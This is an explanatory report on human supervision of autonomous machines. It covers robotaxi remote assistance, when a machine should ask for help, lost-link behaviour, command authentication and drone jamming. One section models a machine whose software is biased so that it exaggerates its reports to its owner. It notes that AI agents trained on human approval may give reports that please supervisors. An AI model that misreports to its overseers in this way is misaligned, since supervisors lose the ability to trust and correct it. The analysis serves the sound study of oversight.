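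During a power cut, requests for help are no longer independent. Suppose 1,000 of the cars are in one city and each requests help every five minutes during an outage. They send 200 requests a minute, and the 2,000 cars elsewhere send another 33. The total of 233 is more than the agents can handle.

If the outage lasts two hours, the daily average rises only from 50 requests a minute to about 65. From that average, a manager would conclude that the agents had been busy less than a third of the time.

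Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing using records of requests by city and time of day, and forecasts of trips and mileage. Such records are a good guide to demand on an ordinary Friday evening, but they contain few examples of rare events that affect the whole fleet. Waymo also has four centres in different places and can shift work between them when one fails, but this adds no capacity when all four are already busy.

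A company could hire enough people for the worst day, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Zoox says it monitors its agents' workload in real time and can call in more staff or reduce the number of taxis available. Taking cars off the road works if the company does it before they stall, because a car already waiting in a junction can't easily return to its depot.

When many cars ask for help because of the same event, many of their questions have the same answer. A single message that the power is out in a district takes a few hundred bits and could replace thousands of separate confirmations. Waymo's update after the blackout takes a similar approach. But a wrong message would reach every car at once, while a wrong answer from one agent usually affects one car.

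### Regulation up to December 2026

Few regulations in force dealt specifically with remote assistance. Markey's office found no federal standards for it in March 2026. An industry group had published a voluntary code in 2023, and in 2025 Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its practice against that code. California has training rules for remote staff and a law on how driverless cars must respond to emergency workers. Zoox must also meet training and reporting conditions under a federal exemption for its unusual vehicles.

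On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill on latency, the location and qualifications of agents, and reporting. He also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate the companies' practices. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he is particularly concerned about agents who work overseas.

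The authorities took firmer action on the cars' behaviour. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct how their software handled school buses. *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after Waymo finished the update. The inquiry is not a finding of fault. NTSB expected its separate investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so its conclusions may not appear until early 2027.

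On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where it called the cars an "imminent hazard". Nusca reports that several cars had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

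At the end of the month, Waymo issued two recalls that covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The fleet had grown by half since February. If the same 70 agents were on duty, each would have had 64 vehicles to serve instead of 43.

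More agents would have solved only part of these problems. A larger staff can respond sooner when a car requests help because its software is uncertain about a closed lane. But if the software wrongly classifies the lane as open, nothing prompts a request, and Waymo's agents don't watch cars that haven't sent one.

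## When should a machine ask for direction, and when should it act on its own?

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars asked for so many confirmations that some answers came too late to help. In Austin, a car asked a sensible question but drove past a school bus because the answer was wrong. A rule for when to ask therefore has to account for delays and human error as well as the machine's uncertainty. A machine should ask when the answer is expected to prevent more loss than asking and waiting would cause.

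Let p be the probability that the machine's own choice is wrong, and q the probability that the choice is still wrong after a person has answered. If a wrong choice costs L and asking costs c, the machine should ask when

(p − q) × L > c.

Suppose the quarry vehicle reaches a flooded stretch of track, which it can cross or avoid by a short detour. If the water is too deep, the vehicle gets stuck and a recovery truck costs $400. An operator who looks at a picture misjudges the water 2% of the time, and each question costs $5 in lost time. If the software estimates a 10% chance of a mistake, asking prevents an expected loss of 8% of $400, or $32, so the vehicle should ask. At 3%, asking prevents an expected loss of only $4, less than the $5 it costs, so the vehicle should proceed without asking. Asking and proceeding alone break even when the chance of a mistake equals q + c/L (3.25% here),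 where q is the operator's error rate, c is the cost of a question, and L is the loss from a mistake.

| Result of a wrong choice (illustrative prices) | Loss | Doubt above which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle backs out of the water | $20 | 27% |
| A truck has to pull it out | $400 | 3.25% |
| The water destroys it | $40,000 | 2.01% |

If the vehicle can back out, driving in slowly to learn the depth costs less than asking. If the damage would be permanent, the cost of asking hardly matters, and the threshold for asking falls almost to the operator's error rate. When the vehicle's chance of error is below that rate, asking makes a mistake more likely. Even with the operator's help, the expected loss in the last row is 2% of $40,000, or $800, so the vehicle should instead take the detour if it costs less than that.

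Whether a mistake is reversible depends partly on when somebody notices it. If an AI agent deletes the wrong file, the file can be restored only until the backup expires. Waiting for direction can also do permanent harm, as when a self-driving car that stops to wait holds up an ambulance.

The cost of asking also changes from hour to hour. If a long queue for the operator raises it from $5 to $50, the threshold in the middle row rises from 3.25% to 14.5%. A machine that tracks the queue length can save its questions for the cases that matter most. But a machine that asks less when operators are busy will also make more mistakes in a storm or a power cut, when its decisions may be least reliable. For actions that could injure someone, stopping in a safe place is usually a better response to a long queue than a higher threshold.

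### When the machine's goal differs from the supervisor's

The rule assumes that the machine and its supervisor agree on what counts as a loss. Economists have studied the effects of disagreement in models where a principal (here the supervisor) depends on a better-informed agent (here the machine).

Suppose a vehicle can measure how fast it can safely inspect a stretch of fence, and its owner can't. The best speed is equally likely to be any value on a scale from 0 to 1. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between the actual speed and the best one. The vehicle's software is tuned to finish early, so it selects a speed too high by a fixed amount b. Both the owner and the software have the value of b.

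An owner who gets no report should choose 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. An owner who lets the vehicle choose its own speed always loses b², which is 0.01 if b is 0.1.

The owner could instead ask the vehicle for the best speed and then set it. If the owner believed every figure, the software would get its preferred speed by reporting 0.1 too much. An owner who knew this would subtract 0.1, the software would then gain by adding more, and exact figures would soon carry no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that such a sender reveals only which of several intervals the true value lies in.

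*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that when b is 0.1, the best such report has two intervals, divided at 0.3. The owner sets the speed at the middle of the reported interval, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the best speed is exactly 0.3, the software's target is 0.4, which is halfway between those two speeds, so the two reports serve it equally well. Below 0.3 it does better by reporting the lower interval, and above 0.3 the upper one. An interval of width w leaves an average loss of w²/12, so the average over both intervals is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The dividing point is 0.5 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25, and from that value of b upwards the report gives the owner no information.

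Delegation therefore does about three times as well as the best strategic report when b is 0.1. Dessein (2002) shows in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal should prefer delegation to communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the fence example, delegation is better until b reaches 0.289, the standard deviation of the best speed. Above that, the owner does better by ignoring the vehicle and choosing a speed of 0.5.

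Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. One likely reason is that the agent shapes its proposals to avoid a veto, so they convey less of what it knows. This is a reason to be wary of requiring approval for every action, but only when a machine's proposals depend on what will win approval. A veto can still be worthwhile as protection against rare, severe mistakes, which Dessein's model does not include.

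### A truthful machine on a narrow link

These models put no limit on the number of bits in a message. Simple arithmetic, which comes from neither paper, extends the example to a vehicle that reports truthfully but can send only R bits per decision. It can then tell the owner which of 2^R equal intervals contains the best speed, and the average loss is

1/(12 × 4^R).

One bit leaves a loss of 0.021, more than the 0.01 from delegation, but two bits reduce it to 0.005. The table compares this with the other arrangements for three values of b.

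| Who sets the speed, and on what information | Loss if b = 0.02 | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, no report | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Owner, best strategic report over an unlimited link | 0.0065 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Owner, truthful one-bit report | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Owner, truthful two-bit report | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Vehicle | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.090 |

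The loss from delegation depends only on the machine's goal, while the loss from a truthful report depends only on the link and how much the owner already knows. Each extra bit halves the value of b at which the owner should take over the decision. Prior knowledge helps in the same way, so if the owner already knew which half of the scale the best speed was in, a single truthful bit would reduce the loss to 0.005.

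Extra capacity doesn't help, however, if the machine reports strategically. When b is 0.1, the two-interval report carries about 0.9 bits of information, even over a faster link. To get more, the owner has to bring the machine's goal closer to the right one or find a way to check its reports.

A slightly unreliable link can help. Blume and colleagues show that if the link replaces one message in 126 at random, the best report known at b = 0.1 has three intervals and the loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Because a "slow" message might be an error, the owner responds to it with a somewhat higher speed. This speed is closer to the best one under the software's objective, so the software has less to gain by exaggerating. The improvement is below 3%, and if the machine is truthful, lost messages only do harm, as in the data-rate theorem.

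### Where the model fails

The owner in this example knows b exactly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls that assumption unrealistic for AI systems. If b is uncertain, the loss from delegation is the average of b², so rare large values count heavily. Suppose b is 0.1 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1 in the other. The average loss is then about 0.02, twice what it would be if b were always 0.1, and an owner who tested the machine a few dozen times might never see the rare case.

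Herrmann and colleagues treat a machine's goals, its accuracy and the actions open to it as separate unknowns. They prove that handing over every possible decision makes sense only if the machine's goals match the owner's almost perfectly, but handing over one kind of decision requires much less. Their example is a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when a dry day is certain. Someone with no other information could let this forecaster decide any bet on rain and never do worse on average, even though the forecaster is far too cautious. Delegation can also change which decisions come up. A vehicle that plans its own routes will meet flooded tracks that its operator would never have sent it near.

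People may also misjudge a machine's goals. In the model from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people who assume that an AI system shares human preferences, or their own, are at least as likely to delegate to it as people who don't. If the assumption is wrong, they delegate too much.

A depth sensor has no goal and gives the same reading whoever benefits. The strategic model is a better fit for AI agents trained on human approval, because training can favour reports that please the supervisor, even if nobody intended it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classes AI output that nobody verifies as "cheap talk", economists' term for messages that take no expense or effort to send, and ranks it below statements that a person can check. In the fence example, the owner could test the reported speed against a sample of photographs showing the ground. This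 would change the calculation, since the original model gives the owner no way to catch an exaggeration.

The model also assumes a single decision and no communication delay. If the ground changes every second and the link has a three-second delay, even a perfect report is out of date, and the vehicle has to set its own speed whatever the value of b.

### Purpose instead of steps

Long before radio, armies had to decide how much to leave to officers who could see what was happening but were far from the commander who knew the campaign's aim. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena, Prussian reformers developed what became known as *Auftragstaktik*, in which an officer receives a goal, the means to reach it and a deadline, and works out the steps alone. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) describes the modern American version, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation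 and the limits on it, and subordinates may depart from earlier instructions that events have made pointless.

The doctrine quotes American field regulations from 1905, which advise against detailed instructions when orders take a long time to arrive and the situation may change meanwhile. An order should "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means." Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, wrote that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work until there is too much of it for one person to do.

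A quarry operator could give a vehicle a purpose and limits instead of a list of waypoints. The order might be to find every place where a person could get through the north fence, finish by four o'clock, stay out of water deeper than 20 centimetres, and call before leaving the site. If a fallen tree blocked the track, a vehicle that can use the stated purpose could photograph the hidden stretch of fence from the far side of the tree and carry on, whereas one with only waypoints would have to stop and ask.

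An order this short works only if the receiver already knows a great deal. Two officers who trained together will probably understand "hold the bridge" in the same way, including what it doesn't permit. The U.S. Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and warns that trust takes time to build. In the fence example, training makes b smaller and gives the commander a better idea of how large it is. A vehicle that has never encountered a tunnel under a fence may not count one as a way through, and the order wouldn't correct that. Its operator could ask for a plan before it sets out, or test it on stretches of fence with known gaps.

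Trust in an officer grows over years of shared work, but a software update can suddenly change how a machine behaves, and the operator then has to repeat the tests. However, what the operator learns about one vehicle applies to every other vehicle running the same software.

Mission command doctrine calls for tighter control when many units must coordinate closely, as in a river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit. Higher risk, legal or ethical ambiguity, and weaker training or trust can also be reasons for tighter control. Some decisions stay with the commander, who can delegate authority but not responsibility. Practice may fall short of the doctrine. In the U.S. Army article *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, published before the 2019 revision, General Townsend, who was in charge of training and doctrine, said that many in the Army found the idea "confusing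 or insincere." An owner who promises a machine freedom of action and then requires approval for every step would have the drawbacks of both approaches.

### Robots that ask when they are unsure

An officer with a broad order is expected to recognise a situation that the order doesn't cover. A robot that plans with a language model has to do the same, but language models often give wrong answers with high confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called KnowNo to address this problem.

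Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot's language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be unreliable, so the researchers test the model beforehand on several hundred example situations in which they know the right option. If the user wants 85% of tasks to succeed, the researchers set a threshold that the right option's probability reached in slightly more than 85% of the examples.

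If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both options pass and the robot asks which one the person means. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that option passes and the robot goes ahead. This method, called conformal prediction, works even when the model's probabilities are poor, because a poor model leads to a lower threshold and more questions. In one comparison without a physical robot, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases and a version of Google's PaLM 2 in 67%, but both reached the target of 85% correct plans.

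For tasks with several steps, KnowNo sets the threshold by the weakest step in each example, so that the success target applies to the whole task. If an 85% target applied to each step separately, a three-step task could succeed only 61% of the time.

In one of their tests, a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, only some of which were in its instructions. In another, a mobile robot put away or threw out objects in an office kitchen. A more recent study, *ENCP* (2026), adapts conformal prediction to a simulated agent that follows written directions through buildings. The agent asks for help when the number of next moves it can't rule out exceeds a limit. The table shows its results for three limits, from the loosest to the strictest.

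| Task | Success without help | Success with help | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Kitchen tasks | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Simulated navigation, more than 15 moves left | 71.2% | 76.9% | 6.4% |
| Simulated navigation, more than 8 moves left | 71.2% | 91.1% | 32.3% |
| Simulated navigation, more than 1 move left | 71.2% | 98.8% | 68.7% |

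The sorting robot succeeded almost twice as often with help, but it asked at least once in 92% of trials, so a person could rarely leave it unattended. Much of this asking was unavoidable, because the researchers had hidden preferences from the robot that only the person could supply. A better model can learn to recognise a metal bowl, but a person would still have to tell it which bowl they want. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions later work that separates these two causes of doubt, ambiguous instructions and difficult tasks.

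The navigation results show diminishing returns. Raising the ask rate from zero to 6.4% added 0.9 percentage points of success for each percentage-point increase in that rate, while raising it from 32.3% to 68.7% added only 0.2. The helper was the simulator, which had the whole map and made no mistakes, so a real person would probably have produced smaller gains. Ren and colleagues also assume correct answers, and their guarantee covers only the choice of plan, not a robot's failure to see an object or its dropping one.

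Neither method accounts for how serious a mistake is. KnowNo counts putting a metal bowl in the microwave as one failure, the same as fetching the wrong drink. A designer could set a stricter target for dangerous actions or penalize each question. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing its accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. Applied roughly to the navigation agent, that formula gives 0.71 with no questions, 0.72 at the lowest ask rate and 0.59 at the highest. It ranks the lowest ask rate, at which the agent fails almost a quarter of the time, above the highest, at which it fails about once in 80 trips, which is reasonable for a robot that fetches drinks but not for one that carries medicine.

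Recent work comes closer to a full rule for when to ask and when to act by estimating whether asking would help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the robot predicts how well it would do alone and with help, given the operator's expertise, and asks only when help is likely to improve the result. Even a very uncertain robot may therefore not ask if the available operator is unlikely to do better.

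The person may also refuse a request for help. MICoBot, the system in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), keeps a running estimate of how likely someone is to help. In one trial, a person turned down two requests in a row and the estimate fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The robot asks for help too often if the estimate is too high, and attempts jobs it does badly if the estimate is too low.

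The wording of a question can affect whether the answer is right. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes earlier software that chooses a more specific request when a short one would be ambiguous. "Which bowl?" is enough for someone standing at the counter, but a remote operator may need a picture and the reason for asking. The longer message uses more bandwidth but may save the operator time.

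All of these methods depend on the robot detecting when it is unsure. KnowNo's guarantee holds only on average, across situations like the examples used to set its threshold. A robot whose threshold was set in office kitchens may assign 0.95 confidence to a wrong option in a hospital kitchen and act on it without asking.

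## What should a machine do when contact is lost?

A machine that loses contact with its supervisor can't get help, so it has only its lost-link behaviour, the actions its designers programmed for this situation. It usually can't tell whether the silence will last two seconds or two days, or whether the fault is in its own radio, the network or the control centre.

Designers can choose from five main defaults: the machine can stop, hold its position, return to its starting point, continue its mission, or hand over to a person on site.

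| Default | Small fixed-wing aircraft | Driverless taxi | Cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Can't stop in the air, and an immediate landing may end on a road | Blocks its lane, and the car behind may hit it | Needs a long distance to stop, then drifts |
| Hold | Can circle until its battery or fuel runs low | Has to park or keep driving around the block | Can hold its position with its engines if it has enough room |
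| Return | May lack the energy, and may cross other aircraft's routes | May have a passenger on board or a closed road in the way | May be days from port |
| Continue | Can follow a known route but can't respond to air traffic control | Works as long as the car needs no help | Reasonable in mid-ocean, dangerous at a harbour entrance |
| Hand over | Works only near a pilot with a second controller | The passenger may be unable to drive, or the car may have no steering wheel | Needs crew on board, who may take minutes to reach the bridge |

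The safest default can change during a trip. Suppose a delivery drone flies at 15 metres per second in still air, has a 24-minute battery and sets out with a tailwind of 5 metres per second. It covers 20 metres of ground per second on the way out but only 10 on the way back, so each minute outward requires two minutes to return. The drone can still fly home if it loses contact in the first eight minutes, but after that it needs somewhere else to land. A ship may do best to keep going in mid-ocean but to anchor near a coast, because if it only stops its engine, a one-knot current carries it about 22 kilometres in twelve hours.

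A driverless car that stops as a safety measure can leave its passengers in fast traffic and block the road, as happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes minor collisions and riders stranded on an expressway, although police reported no injuries. Police blamed a suspected system failure, which may or may not have involved lost contact, but the stops were dangerous whatever the cause.

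A machine needs a plan for losing contact, with different responses for different stages of its trip. Other people may need that plan before the link fails. For example, an air traffic controller can keep other aircraft away from the route of a drone that has lost contact only if the operator has already shared it.

### The minimal risk condition

When a car can't or shouldn't finish its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering society that publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the situation, the car may stop in its lane, pull over or drive to a depot. A car with no human driver to fall back on must reach this state by itself.

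The definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a reduction in risk, so a car that stops in a tunnel may meet it and still be in serious danger.

Even stopping requires enough working equipment to detect the problem and then keep sensing the road, steering and braking until the car is stationary. A gentle stop from 100 kilometres an hour, slowing by 2 metres per second every second, takes about 14 seconds and 190 metres. If the car is to leave the traffic, it also needs a gap in the next lane and a map or sensors good enough to find a suitable place. Somebody has to collect the car afterwards, wherever it stops.

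A car that has lost only its link can do all of this and might drive several kilometres to a car park. A car whose main computer has failed may have only a backup that brakes in a straight line. The control centre may receive nothing from either car, so its staff can't tell from the silence which kind of stop to expect.

### Permission that expires

A supervisor can give a machine permission that lasts until somebody revokes it, or permission that expires unless somebody renews it. A dead link blocks both revocations and renewals, so the machine keeps acting unsupervised under the first arrangement and stops under the second. Suppose a drone is spraying a field when its link fails, and a minute later a child walks into the field. If the drone has permission until further notice, the operator's order to stop never arrives and the drone sprays until its tank is empty. If its permission expires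 after 30 seconds without renewal, it stops spraying before the child arrives.

Railways have long used the same principle. Many trains brake automatically if the driver doesn't press a pedal or button at regular intervals.

Designers have to define inaction for each machine. The drone can stop spraying, but it can't stop flying in mid-air, so its permission to spray should expire while its permission to go home and land should not. The time limit also has to suit the link. A 30-second permission would expire on its way to Mars, so controllers send a Mars rover a route that ends at a set place.

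Renewals take little data. A 200-bit message every ten seconds averages 20 bits per second. The greater burden is on the supervisor's attention. If a computer sends the renewals automatically, they continue even if the supervisor falls asleep. A supervisor who has to press a button every 30 seconds for each of ten machines presses one every three seconds on average, and will probably start doing so without looking.

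A link may also fail in only one direction. If the machine's reports stop while the renewals still get through, the machine keeps its permission even though nobody can see what it is doing. The control station can prevent this by renewing permission only when it has received a recent report.

### How many missed signals mean a lost link?

Engineers often call this kind of regular signal a heartbeat. A machine that stops at the first missed heartbeat will stop very often on an ordinary radio link, but each extra miss it tolerates may let it run longer without supervision.

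Suppose a control station sends one heartbeat a second, and the link loses each one independently with a probability of 1%. The probability of losing two in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a machine that stops after two misses in a row makes about nine false stops a day. The table is for machines that run day and night and resume after each false stop.

| Misses before stopping | Time since last heartbeat | Distance at 50 km/h | False stops, one machine | False stops per day, fleet of 3,000 |
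|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 s | 28 m | About 9 a day | About 26,000 |
| 3 | 3 s | 42 m | One every 12 days | About 260 |
| 4 | 4 s | 56 m | One every 3 years | About 3 |

Waiting for a third miss prevents 99% of the false stops and leaves the machine unsupervised for only one more second, so stopping after two misses is hard to justify on these figures.

The calculation holds only if losses are independent, but real links often fail in bursts, for example when a vehicle passes behind a building. Suppose the link still loses 1% of heartbeats, but always ten in a row. It has about 86 gaps a day, and each gap stops the machine whether the limit is two, three or four misses. A limit of eleven would prevent these stops, but the machine could travel 153 metres without supervision. A designer therefore needs to measure how long the gaps last as well as the average loss. A failed radio mast can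 also cut off every car that depends on it, and those cars may all stop within the same few seconds and need help from the same staff.

A machine can respond to lost contact in stages. It might slow from 50 to 20 kilometres an hour after two seconds without a message and stop after twelve. Ignoring braking time, it would travel about 83 metres before it began to stop, compared with 167 metres if it stayed at full speed. It would keep moving through a ten-second gap.

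### False, old and blocked commands

Anyone who can send a machine commands it accepts as genuine can control it from a distance, and a weakness in one vehicle's link may exist across the fleet. An attacker can forge a command, record a real one and send it again later, or block the link with radio noise.

Authentication protects against forged commands. In a common method, the control station and the machine share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from each command and sends the two together. The machine repeats the calculation and discards the command if the codes differ. An attacker who has to guess a 64-bit code has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right on each attempt.

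A command that an attacker records and resends still has a valid code, so the machine needs another way to reject it. The station can number its commands and include the number when it calculates the code. If the machine has already accepted command 4,812, it rejects any later copy. But an attacker who records command 4,813 and blocks the original can deliver the copy an hour later, while its number is still new to the machine. An expiry time inside the message prevents this, as long as the machine's clock is right. It also stops the machine from carrying out old steering commands when a broken link recovers.

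The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has security requirements for drones' command links. According to ITU, these requirements cover authentication, protection against altered and replayed messages, confidentiality and control over who has access.

Authentication can't make a blocked message arrive. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen the key or taken over the control centre, or against an authorised operator who makes a mistake. False satellite-positioning signals can mislead a machine without interfering with its command link.

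Blocking a machine's link also triggers its lost-link behaviour, so anyone with a jammer can set that behaviour off. If a truck always stops when it loses contact, a thief can choose where it stops. If a drone always flies straight home, an attacker can end its mission and find out where its operator is. Armies facing constant jamming have had to design around this problem. A civil designer can make the default less useful to an attacker by letting the machine continue to a guarded place, but only if the machine can get there unaided.

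### Civil rules in December 2026

ICAO's rules for the command link apply to remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. The rules start on 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2021), where "C2" means command and control. Countries put such standards into effect through their own laws. For example, the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority published a national version under the same title in 2024, with the same starting date.

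Under these rules, the link is normal as long as the pilot can actively manage the flight safely and in time. An interruption begins when the link stops transmitting, becomes too slow or delivers unreliable data. If the problem lasts longer than a set limit, the "lost C2 Link decision time," the link counts as lost. The rules don't specify this limit in seconds because it depends on the airspace. An aircraft near a busy airport might need a much shorter limit than an aircraft over an empty sea.

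The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority requires the pilot to take some action before normal control resumes after a lost signal returns. This probably keeps an aircraft from switching back and forth on an intermittent link. The pilot must also be alerted if the system that monitors the link fails, so that they don't mistake a broken monitor for a working link. The aircraft must be able to confirm at any time that an authorised station is controlling it. Operators have to log each loss with its time, the aircraft's location and, where practicable, the probable cause. Over many flights, these logs would provide the gap lengths for the heartbeat calculation.

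These link rules define when contact is lost, but they don't specify which of the five defaults to use. The start date for the wider rules on operating such aircraft is uncertain. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, from ICAO's magazine, says they apply from 26 November 2026. Eugenio Diotalevi, who represented air traffic controllers on ICAO's expert panel, had only partial information when he reported that the standards had been postponed to November 2028. A later report from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, says ICAO's technical commission recommended November 2030 for the operating rules. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, quotes ICAO as still "finalizing" provisions on command-link procedures and systems. An operator therefore has to check which rules its own country has put into force.

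In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a general rule on drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version has been under government review since 10 July 2026 and that the FAA has until 7 December to issue it. The proposal would require operators to report unplanned landings, loss of control and security breaches, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. These reports could show regulators how often lost-link plans fail.

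A voluntary international code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships took effect on 1 July 2026. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, published it in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Under the code, a ship that can no longer operate within its approved limits should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined and tested in advance. A ship may need several of these states, and the code calls for a risk assessment of each. The ship's anchoring gear should work by remote command or automatically, since a ship that has lost contact can't receive an order to drop anchor.

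The ship should also tell its remote operators when it enters a fallback state. If the main link has failed, that notice needs another route. Under the code, a single failure should not reduce the ship's connectivity. If capacity falls, the most important data should go first. Only one place may control the ship at a time, which prevents two centres from giving conflicting orders after a handover. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* explains that a human master remains responsible throughout, even from ashore.

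The code also deals with a control centre that attackers have taken over. Such a centre may hold valid keys, so the ship would accept its commands as genuine. The operator therefore needs a separate way to cut the centre off. The ship then enters a fallback state or another location takes control, and the centre may reconnect only after someone confirms it is secure. Because the defence against this attack is to cut contact, the ship's safety depends on how well it can manage alone.

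Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version of the code. Until then, governments can decide whether to apply the code.

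## How has jamming changed human control of weapons?

Civil operators can treat lost contact as an occasional fault, but Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's links, so anyone who builds an attack drone for the war in Ukraine must expect contact to fail, often just before the drone reaches its target. Many of these weapons are first-person-view drones, small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the drone's video through goggles and steers it into the target from several kilometres away. This is teleoperation, so the attack depends on both directions of the link. The pilot needs the video to see where the drone is heading and has to send commands to change its course.

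Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report doesn't name the source of the estimate, and most casualty figures in this war come from one of the armies or its allies. The figure also covers all kinds of drones, so it can't show how well any particular way of countering jamming works.

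### How jamming breaks the link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver is listening to. The more noise there is, the fewer bits get through. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a channel can carry at most

C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where W is the channel's width in hertz, S is the power of the signal at the receiver and N is the power of the noise.

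If the signal on a channel 10 million hertz wide is 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 67 million bits per second, which is ample for video. If the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal, the limit falls to about 144,000, which is far too low for the quarry vehicle's 3 million bits of video but enough in theory for its 5,000 bits of joystick commands. With noise 10,000 times as strong as the signal, the limit is about 1,400, which is too low even for the commands. Real radios usually fail well before these limits.

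A jammer mounted on a truck works best against a drone attacking that truck, because radio power falls with the square of distance. If the pilot's transmitter is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre away, the noise reaching the drone is 100 times as strong as the commands. When the jammer is 100 metres away, the noise is 10,000 times as strong.

A powerful jammer can drown out the video at the pilot's end, because the signal from the drone's small transmitter is weak by the time it arrives. Hills and buildings may also block both signals as the drone descends, even without jamming.

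### New frequencies, glass fibre and on-board guidance

The simplest response is to move to frequencies that the enemy isn't jamming. Some radios do this many times a second, in an order that only the sender and receiver know. A jammer that has to cover fifty channels instead of one can put only a fiftieth of its power into each. Noise that was 100 times as strong as the signal is then only twice as strong, and the limit on the data rate rises from 144,000 to almost 6 million bits per second, which is enough for video again.

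The pilot still makes every decision, including whether to break off at the last moment. But the enemy searches for the new frequencies and builds jammers for them, so units have to keep replacing radios and antennas. They also have to agree on who uses which frequency, or their own jammers may bring down their own drones.

A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands as light, which radio noise can't disturb, through a hair-thin glass thread that unwinds from a spool as it flies. Russian forces were flying such drones by 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. The picture stays sharp all the way to the ground, even behind a hill, and light takes only about 50 microseconds to travel ten kilometres of fibre. The drone also sends no radio signals that could reveal it.

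The thread uses up some of the weight the drone can carry. If it weighs 70 grams per kilometre, twenty kilometres of it take up almost half the load of a drone that can lift 3 kilograms, not counting the spool. The thread also limits the drone's range, catches on trees and may lead the enemy back to the pilot. But as long as it doesn't break, a person chooses the target and can turn the drone away until impact.

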